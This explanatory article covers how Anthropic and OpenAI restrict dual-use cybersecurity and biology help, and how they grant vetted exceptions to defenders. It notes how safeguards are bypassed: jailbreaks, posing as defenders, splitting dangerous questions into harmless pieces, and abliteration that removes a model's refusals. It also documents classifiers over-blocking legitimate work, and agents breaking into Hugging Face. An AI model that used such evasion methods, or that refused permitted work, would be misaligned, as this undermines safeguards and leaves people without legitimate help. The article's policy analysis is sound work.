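# Exceptions to AI safety restrictions for individuals and research institutions

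## What do AI safety restrictions block, and what is an exception?

AI safety restrictions are the rules and technical measures that AI companies use to keep their models from helping people do serious harm. These models are large general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Some are now good enough at breaking into computer systems, and at planning biological research, to give real help to a criminal or a hostile state. A hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory could use the same help, and might type the same request to get it. Work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called "dual-use". Companies block much of it for everyone because they can rarely tell a user's purpose from the request alone. An exception is permission for a named person or organisation to use a model in ways that the restrictions deny to ordinary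 users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both grant exceptions in cybersecurity and biology.

### The layers of restriction

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Companies stack several, on the expectation that each will sometimes fail.

The outermost layer is Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who uses a Claude model. It bans, among many other things, designing weapons, writing malicious software and entering computer systems without the owner's authorization. The policy does not itself block any use, but according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), it determines what the company trains into the model and what its staff look for afterwards.

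The next restriction is refusal training. While developing a model, developers train it to decline dangerous requests, so that the refusal comes from the model itself. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). But people keep finding unusual phrasings, or "jailbreaks", that get a model to answer anyway.

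Companies add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during the conversation and block the ones they flag. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two models that Anthropic released to the general public in 2026, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the targets, which include offensive hacking, dual-use biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI models.

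When a request is flagged, the system can refuse it or use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model. Fable sends flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse too. Software developers who reach Fable through its programming interface get no fallback unless they set one up. The switch is a small loss for someone with a passing question, but for a chemist who designs drug molecules all day, it removes most of the reason to pay for the stronger model.

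The last layer applies to accounts. Some misuse shows only across many conversations, so Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for suspicious patterns. It may warn a user, slow or limit the account, or close it. Anthropic states in the policy that being blocked by a classifier is not, on its own, evidence of a violation.

### Prohibited conduct and dual-use work

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests: prohibited use, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign use. Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is prohibited use. A penetration test, in which a company has specialists break into its own network to find weak points, is high-risk dual-use. Scanning publicly reachable systems is low-risk dual-use, and fixing a known bug is benign use.

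Anthropic restricts the top two groups for different reasons. It prohibits actions that help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use actions are also dangerous, but security professionals perform them every working day, and whether they are legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic expected to block these high-risk actions for all Fable 5 users until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

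Exceptions apply to this second kind of work. Members of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* get looser safeguards for tasks such as testing exploits, but no member at any level may use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline by flooding it), or any request with a stated malicious intent. Similarly, in biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the company still blocks anything associated with weapons.

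Anthropic's policy expressly allows penetration testing with the owner's permission, but the classifier blocks it anyway because the permission is in a contract and not in the request. An exception of this type therefore restores, for one customer, something the policy already allowed, without changing the policy. Anthropic separately reserves the right to change the policy itself by contract with certain government customers.

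The border between the groups is not fixed either. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on its prohibited list, such as evading antivirus software, but it keeps them there because they are so common in real attacks. The dual-use list also changes. In July, Anthropic wanted to let Fable 5 find only software flaws that other widely available models could also find. By September, with Fable 5.1, it allowed searching for vulnerabilities in general but still diverted penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and scanning compiled programs. How much work needs an exception therefore depends partly on what rival models already do for any user.

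Biology is harder to sort because the same step can be both dangerous and useful. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples, and also says that people with hostile aims know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

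### Why harmless requests get blocked

A classifier in effect places each request on a scale from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, and its designers choose the point at which blocking begins. It can mistakenly let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). In these fields, false negatives are much worse, because one could help somebody make a weapon, while a false positive wastes a student's afternoon. Designers therefore start blocking well inside the harmless part of the scale, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocked range the "safety margin."

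This problem is worse because harmful requests are presumably rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier would be right about 99% of the time, yet it would block about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one.

The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and move the boundary only slightly, so the requests they get past the classifier were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says an incident in June 2026 was of this kind. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so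 it suspended the model for everyone. Its own tests then showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic said when it announced the change. Anthropic made the same tradeoff on a larger scale in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months.

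Better classifiers do reduce some of this blocking. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The next two releases of Fable reduced blocks further. In early testing, Fable 5.2, the November version, produced about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic rates its safeguards as equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

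But greater precision can't resolve every case. Most of those gains concern requests that a careful reader would recognise as innocent, such as a patient's question about a lab result. OpenAI's standard example of a request that could be innocent or harmful is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send before patching a product and a thief might send about stolen code. Because the wording is identical, only information about the sender can distinguish the two cases, and exception programmes exist to collect it.

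### One model under two sets of safeguards

Special access often means access to the same model the public uses, but with looser safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted applicants.

The test scores in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* give a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on, so whenever a classifier flagged a cybersecurity task, the older Opus 4.8 finished it. The two models have the same underlying ability, so the five-point gap comes from those handovers.

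According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company replaced both models on November 9, 2026 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model under two names. Both have the same price per unit of text. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards therefore make little difference to an ordinary user on most work, but they do limit people whose whole job is in a restricted field.

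This type of exception amounts to a setting on an account, because the model stays the same. The company can loosen one group of safeguards at a time. For example, a biologist approved for Mythos gets safeguards suited to professional research in the life sciences, while all the others stay in force. The company can later narrow or withdraw the permission, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. Anthropic also warns approved security teams that classifiers will still sometimes block work their approval covers.

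A company can also offer some of the restricted capability without granting an exception. Anthropic's enterprise customers, for example, can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme. The product runs on Mythos 5.2, scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Anthropic limits what the product does much more than who can use it.

### From structured access to the programmes of 2026

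All of this depends on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. Toby Shevlane named that arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 paper. He proposed that developers of potentially dangerous systems let people use them through an interface the developer controls, instead of publishing them outright or keeping them entirely private. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, doesn't have this control. It can't usefully grant exceptions, because users can remove the restrictions themselves.

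Shevlane's idea concerned access in general, and the step to giving different people different access came later. In 2025 OpenAI set out plans for life scientists, acknowledging that its standard safeguards could cause considerable friction for legitimate researchers. It intended the resulting programme for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company, and applicants had to apply through their account representative.

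Exceptions for cybersecurity work followed on a larger scale. In February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which tied permissions to a user's identity. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos models only to a small group of chosen partners, and in October it opened its cybersecurity programme to more applicants, including some individuals. In under two years, the usual way to get an exception changed from asking an account manager to filling in an application form.

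### Three kinds of exception

The simplest kind of exception gives approved users fewer refusals on a general model. Mythos is one example, and Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's programme, is another. OpenAI describes the programme's benefit as "reduced refusals on supported models". The Stack reported that when OpenAI introduced the tier in August 2026, the model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which ordinary customers could also use.

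Giving access to a specially trained model goes further than loosening safeguards. Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for offensive security work, came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built for requests that general models often refuse, particularly vulnerability research and writing exploits, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. (A newer version seems to exist already, since by November Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with a "GPT-6 Cyber".) Extra training may add abilities that no public model has, while loosening safeguards exposes abilities that the public model already has. A mistaken approval could therefore do more harm when it gives access to a specially trained model.

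Permission to test the model itself is different because it may not involve loosening any safeguards. The tester may want them at full strength in order to test them, but needs assurance that the attempt won't lead to a closed account. Anthropic's policy forbids users to bypass its safeguards, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Somebody has to try, or the company would learn of weaknesses only from attackers. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it commissioned two outside organisations to attack the cybersecurity safeguards, and it takes reports of possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service on which researchers report security flaws to companies.

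## When do exceptions do more good than harm?

An exception does more good than harm when the benefit to the legitimate users it admits exceeds the harm done by the few malicious ones it also admits. Nobody knows all the numbers in that comparison, but setting it out is useful because people who disagree about exceptions often disagree about one particular number.

### Why it helps to know who is asking

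Since the wording of a dual-use request doesn't reveal its purpose, a safeguard based only on the text will block some researchers. Wybitul (2025) adds in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that it will also help some attackers. They can split a dangerous question, such as how to alter a virus to evade antibodies, into ordinary questions that each look harmless.

Anyone can type that they work at a hospital, and according to teiss, a security news site, attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defence. Facts that someone outside the conversation can confirm, such as an employer or a biosafety certificate, are harder to fake. Wybitul wants providers to sort dual-use knowledge into categories and unlock each one for users who hold the matching credential.

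Part of this argument is close to airtight. If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user loses anything, since they can ignore the offer and accept the refusal as before. Safety is another matter. It stays where it was only if the checks stop nearly every attacker, and Wybitul takes it that providers can make them strict enough. (Asking for credentials where the model now answers freely would cost more, though perhaps not a lot. By Wybitul's estimate, even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would touch only 0.85% of queries.)

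Blocking everybody also disrupts legitimate work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for an exception, but he objected to waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention and handing over an identity document for an application that Anthropic might reject. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this kind of friction a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to record how often their models refuse so that they can plan around it.

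Two sets of tests indicate the size of the penalty better than complaints can. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With approval for defensive work, they still blocked 46. With approval for authorised attacks on a client's systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

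OpenAI's figures from August 2026 follow a similar pattern. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, and the version available to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue answered 2%. Daybreak Blue approval is therefore almost no help to defenders who need advanced work, though the 2% doesn't measure its value for the less advanced work that makes up much of defense.

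Cybersecurity also has an argument for exceptions that goes beyond fairness to blocked users. It is usually called "differential access", and it means deliberately giving defenders better tools than attackers can get. Refusing everyone doesn't keep a capability from attackers for long, because they can steal a model, build one, or use a public one that is slightly behind. If defenders must wait in the meantime, the restriction widens the gap between attackers and defenders that it was meant to close. On this view, a developer should promote modest capabilities to everyone, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the strongest by default, while still serving some defenders even then. Priority should go to organisations that can hold the tool securely and whose repairs protect many other people, such as a browser maker, whose fix reaches everyone who installs the update.

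### What approved users have found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the first to test this. It received Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, while Anthropic was offering it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Firefox 150 then shipped with fixes for 271 security bugs that the model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

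Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on warning signs, such as a particular kind of memory error, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could have used the bug. Firefox has several layers of defence, so most attackers would need to combine multiple bugs to take over a computer.

Mozilla's software and staff also contributed to these results. Mozilla had already built a pipeline that runs models on chosen files, tests the possible bugs they report and removes duplicates, and it had found serious bugs this way with the public Claude Opus 4.6. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla says switching to Mythos improved every stage of the pipeline, but it didn't run the older model through the April effort for comparison. The jump from 30 to 423 therefore reflects the combined effect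 of the model, the pipeline and the staff.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used the same model, Mythos Preview, to find about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers a rough comparison with other leading models, which found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" in the same setup but usually stopped there. Mythos Preview also combined several minor bugs into one working attack and ran it as proof. This saved Cloudflare's engineers time because they didn't have to debate whether a bug was real before acting on it. The benefit of the exception was therefore the proofs and the bugs that other models would have missed, which is much less than the benefit of finding all 2,000 bugs.

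Bugs also have to be fixed once they are found. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few of them fixed the bug but broke something else.

Sources disagree on how far repairs have caught up since then. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck also tracked 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws, and found that attackers had exploited only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities.

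These criticisms of Anthropic's open-source scanning are fair, but they reveal little about what approved users did with their access. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public list leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 on the list. The CVE count is also too low, because Mozilla files its internal discoveries in bulk, with 316 bugs in Firefox 150 appearing under three catalogue entries. A low rate of exploitation could mean either that the bugs were useless to attackers or that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time.

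Anthropic's own total is much larger. The Hacker News reports it as at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Outsiders can't check most of it. It also counts only flaws, and nobody has estimated how many attacks the repairs prevented. The total comes from organisations that Anthropic picked for their importance, about 50 at first and approximately 150 more in June 2026. A freelance tester with the same access would probably do far less good for others. The evidence therefore supports exceptions for large software makers quite well, but it has little bearing on exceptions for anyone else.

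### A rule for approving a class of applicants

Suppose a company is deciding whether to approve a whole class of applicants, such as penetration testers at registered firms. It gains the benefit to each legitimate user, multiplied by the number of them. It loses the expected harm from each malicious user, multiplied by the number of those. Approval is worthwhile when the first product is larger. Dividing both by the number of malicious users gives a more convenient form. Approve the class when:

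(legitimate users per malicious user) × (benefit per legitimate user) > expected harm per malicious user

"Expected" harm is an average that includes malicious users who try and fail. If one in a thousand would cause $1 trillion of damage and the others would cause none, the expected harm is $1 billion per malicious user.

An exception's harms and benefits should both be measured by uplift, meaning what the exception adds to what a person could do anyway. If a criminal could have found the same flaw with a public model, revealing it to them through an exception did no extra damage. Benefits should be counted the same way, so Cloudflare's comparison with other models matters more to the rule than its total of 2,000 bugs.

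The following numbers are invented. Of 100,000 applicants, 99,990 are legitimate and 10 are malicious. Vetting approves 90% of the legitimate ones and 5% of the malicious ones. Each legitimate user gains $10,000 from the exception, and each malicious user does an expected $1 billion of harm.

| | Approve everyone | Approve after vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users approved | 99,990 | 89,991 |
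| Malicious users approved, on average | 10 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate users per malicious user | 9,999 | about 180,000 |
| Total benefit | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total expected harm | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

In this example, the left side of the rule comes to about $100 million per malicious user without vetting. That is well short of the $1 billion in harm, so the company should refuse the whole class. With vetting, the left side rises to about $1.8 billion, which exceeds the harm, so the company should approve those who pass. The increase comes entirely from the checks, which multiply the ratio by 18 (90% divided by 5%).

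Now suppose the expected harm is $1 trillion per malicious user, as it might be for help with starting a pandemic. Even with vetting, the expected harm from approval would be more than 500 times the expected benefit. For approval to do more good than harm, vetting would have to let through no more than about one in 11,000 malicious applicants while still approving 90% of legitimate ones. No company has shown that it can vet this accurately. At that level of harm, the sensible policy is to refuse this class of exceptions and look for a narrower permission with much less expected harm.

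A company can use the rule to decide whether approving is better than refusing, but not how strict to be. Harsher vetting might approve 50% of legitimate applicants and 1% of malicious ones. That would improve the ratio again, to about 500,000 legitimate users for each malicious one. But at $1 billion of harm, the net gain is $400 million under either scheme, because the harsher one turns away another 40,000 legitimate users. A company that looked only at the ratio would keep tightening its checks long after doing so had stopped helping.

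### Where the numbers could be wrong

The proportion of malicious applicants is the obvious unknown. The example has 10 in 100,000. If there were 18, with everything else unchanged, approval after vetting would do slightly more harm than good. No survey could tell 10 from 18. A company can count the malicious applicants it catches, but not the ones who fool it, who are the ones that matter here. If an approval depends on a difference this small, the company doesn't really know whether to grant it.

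Vetting will also work less well on attackers who prepare for it. The 5% figure might be accurate for people who only lie on a form, but a criminal group can buy a real employee's account, and an intelligence service can set up a real security firm and run it for a year. In the example, approval stops being worthwhile once about 9% of malicious applicants pass. The attackers most able to prepare are probably also the most able to do damage, so those who pass would be more dangerous than the average malicious applicant. The company should therefore use the expected harm from those who pass in the rule, not the average for all malicious applicants.

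Rare, enormous losses also matter. In the example with vetting and $1 billion of harm, the average gain is $400 million. There is a 60% chance that no malicious user gets through, which would give a gain of about $900 million, and a 40% chance that at least one does, which would give an expected loss of $100 million or more. A company might accept this as one bet among many. It should be more careful if a single bad outcome could kill thousands of people, since later successes wouldn't make up for those deaths.

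The size of those losses is also very hard to estimate. The $1 billion in expected harm could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the expected harm is $10 billion and approval is no longer justified. No one can tell which probability is right, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to check against. Cybersecurity offers more evidence because attacks are frequent and victims can usually restore their systems, although an attack on a power grid could also be catastrophic.

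I would not trust the rule to give a precise answer, but it does separate clear cases from close ones. If approval passes by a factor of a hundred, errors of this kind probably don't matter. If it passes by a factor of two, as in the example, the company should get better evidence first. And since the harm varies so much from one task to another, it makes more sense to approve a biologist for particular kinds of work than for all work.

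### No exceptions, or looser rules for everyone

A company could avoid this guesswork by granting no exceptions. Nobody could then deceive its reviewers, and a stolen account would give no more access than the public already has. Approval can remove a lot of protection at once. Cloudflare received Mythos Preview without the extra safeguards of public models, leaving only the model's own refusals, which were inconsistent. The model declined to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, with the code unchanged. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals can't serve as a complete safety boundary.

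Under this policy, defenders could still use packaged products such as Claude Security. Anthropic reports that Claude Security helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, when it ran on the public Claude Opus 4.7. Maintainers had patched 75 serious open-source bugs by the same date, far fewer mainly because the companies using Claude Security were fixing their own code. A developer could also run attack tests for its customers without giving them access to its strongest model.

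This argument is strong when the possible harm is catastrophic and a packaged product can do most of the useful work. It is weaker for open-ended research, because nobody can design a product for questions that haven't been asked yet. It also leaves out the harm that refusal can cause. If a hospital's testers can't reproduce an attack that criminals are already using, patients bear some of the risk.

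Another critic, Saxe (2026), argues the opposite in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*: companies should offer their best cybersecurity capabilities widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly. Saxe reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers gain less from AI than defenders do, on this view, because they can already break into almost any organisation. They also have good reason to avoid a model whose owner is monitoring them.

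Saxe thinks the uplift per attacker is small. If it is small enough (below about $100 million in the invented example), approval satisfies the rule without any vetting. Vetting would then only delay people like the engineer with the one-line fix.

One problem with Saxe's policy is that attackers have used monitored models by passing themselves off as defenders, as the breaches that teiss describes show. Another is that the people who gain most may be those with little skill, who could not break into much before. Saxe's point about skilled teams doesn't cover them. And when a model finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, releasing it to everyone gives attackers time to find the same flaws before they are fixed. Saxe's policy looks right for tasks where a mistake does little harm and monitoring can catch it in time, but it would be reckless for a task where one answer is enough to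 do the damage.

### If attackers can download a model anyway

An engineer complains on ./techtipsy that criminals don't apply for exceptions. They use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. WYSU (2026) reported that removing safeguards has become much easier, partly because of a method called "abliteration", which alters a model's parameters so that it can no longer refuse requests.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* goes further, arguing that limiting the leading companies' models to selected users is futile because any advantage those companies still have amounts to a few months. The Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller, cheaper model and better software around it, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3, an open model that rivals the American ones.

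Some defenders have drawn the same conclusion. Security researchers told TechCrunch in July 2026 that they had moved to open-weight models. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face said that it could not use the hosted commercial models to analyse the attack and had turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run without sending data outside. Its co-founder Clement Delangue then called for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", to have powerful models without restrictions. LRQA notes that Hugging Face has a commercial interest in promoting such models. That is a reason to discount Delangue's general conclusion, but Hugging Face still had to respond to an attack without help from the hosted models.

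The reply to all this is that a model some months behind is not the same as the best one. Cloudflare's experience in May suggests where the difference lies. Other models could find many of the bugs but usually couldn't turn them into a working attack, and the working attack is what a criminal needs. Aisle's result concerns finding vulnerabilities, so the two are compatible. (Open models have improved since May, and so have the restricted ones.)

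A few months of early access to a stronger model can also give defenders enough time to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything comparable. Britain's AI Security Institute put one open model in the GLM line roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. By convention, researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and maintainers take about two weeks on average to patch a serious bug that Mythos Preview finds. But early access helps only if maintainers fix the flaws before comparable open models arrive.

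Once an open-weight model can do a task, approving a malicious user for that task adds little harm, and approving a legitimate one adds little benefit. The exception is then mostly paperwork, and it is better to lift the restriction for everybody, as Anthropic partly did when it let Fable 5 look for flaws that other public models could find. The objection is therefore sound for tasks that open models can already do, but premature for the rest. A company that vets applicants has to keep checking which tasks open models can do, because the list grows every few months.

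## How do cybersecurity exception programmes work?

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak are the most developed exception programmes in cybersecurity. Both have tiers. Anthropic offers the same models at every tier and allows more kinds of work at higher ones, while OpenAI's higher tiers mostly unlock newer and more specialised models. Both companies change their rules often. The rules described here were in force at Anthropic on December 2, 2026 and at OpenAI on November 30.

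### From the first pilot to the present tiers

OpenAI started with individuals when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026. Those who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks on security work. OpenAI expected many capable models, some open-weight, to be widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its own strongest models first. Teams that needed a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only level.

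Anthropic started with large organisations. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 participants it chose access to Claude Mythos Preview, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). The aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to an early version of the Cyber Verification Program. It was free, had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

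A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, the highest of which included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised objective criteria and automated checks because it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Glasswing did decide this centrally, but OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted, so the two programmes were more alike than OpenAI's statement suggests.

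OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels as they stood in May with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When asked for a program that exploits the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test server.

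OpenAI introduced the Daybreak name the same month, according to The Hacker News (2026), and divided access into Blue and Red in August. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Google, one of the first participants, took part as a recipient. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading AI labs as converging on selective access, citing OpenAI's programme and the one Anthropic was preparing.

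Anthropic opened that programme on October 6. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers to replace both Glasswing and the older single-level programme. All three included Mythos. Anthropic had begun with chosen partners but was now taking applications from individuals. OpenAI had begun with a check that any individual could try to pass, but by then it was reserving its strongest tools for organisations.

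### Anthropic's three tiers

The programme is for people whose work Claude's cybersecurity safeguards block, and it changes only those safeguards. Users don't need an exception to have Claude review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Organisations can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who find flaws in return for rewards from companies. Applicants need only pass an identity check and describe their work, though organisations must also attest that they have basic account security. Anthropic will tighten the security requirement on December 15. An organisation can give this access to as many employees as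 it likes.

Red Team Access adds the offensive work: penetration testing, imitating the methods of known attackers, and writing exploits and attack tools. Only organisations can apply, and each can enrol up to 75 people. The evidence depends on the applicant:

- **A company's own testing team** must show that the company has a serious security programme. A current certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard, would do, as would a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The company also names the team and its lead, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and offers proof of skill, such as professional certifications, published research or an internal test report with the secrets removed.
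- **A security or testing firm** needs only one proof in its own name, such as accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw.
- **A smaller testing firm without such a proof** must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with certifications, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
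- **A government testing team** provides roughly what a company's team does, but without the proof of a wider security programme.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot, which makes simple lies harder. An intelligence service that had run a front company for a year would meet the age requirement, but it would still need two certified testers and some record of real work. The CVE credit looks like the weakest proof on the list, because one recent credit can be enough and credits are probably getting easier to earn now that AI models find thousands of flaws.

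The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems whose failure could endanger many people or halt the economy, such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that move money between banks. An applicant must prove that it is authorised to test these systems and list the planned work that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and limits each organisation to 25 people.

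Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for the strictest tier, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. However, Anthropic said in October that Glasswing's members are moving into the strictest tier without a new review for current models. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, so the tier probably includes many that Anthropic chose under older criteria and for other work. Mozilla, for example, used its access to find bugs in a browser.

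Customers who reach Claude through Anthropic's developer console face a strict limit on how many people the exception can cover. Every administrator counts towards the total, and if an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the exception until it is back under. An organisation can enrol only members of the team it named in its application. A bank with 200 testers would have to choose which of them get the looser safeguards. The limit also leaves fewer accounts for a thief to steal and fewer insiders who could misuse one.

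In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, openly malicious requests, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference. For example, a team with Specialized Access may use Claude to find out whether an attacker could reach a power station's controls, but not to damage the turbines.

Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 indicated that, for exploit work, moving from Defense to Red Team matters far more than moving from no approval to Defense.

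### Decisions and refusals

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. In October, its target was seven business days for any application. Applicants who request a high tier but already qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

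A genuine security business can still fail to get an exception. Anthropic listed several reasons in October, including that it can't confirm what an organisation does, or that a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because such companies are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use. Even an honest applicant can have customers who want the tool for attack.

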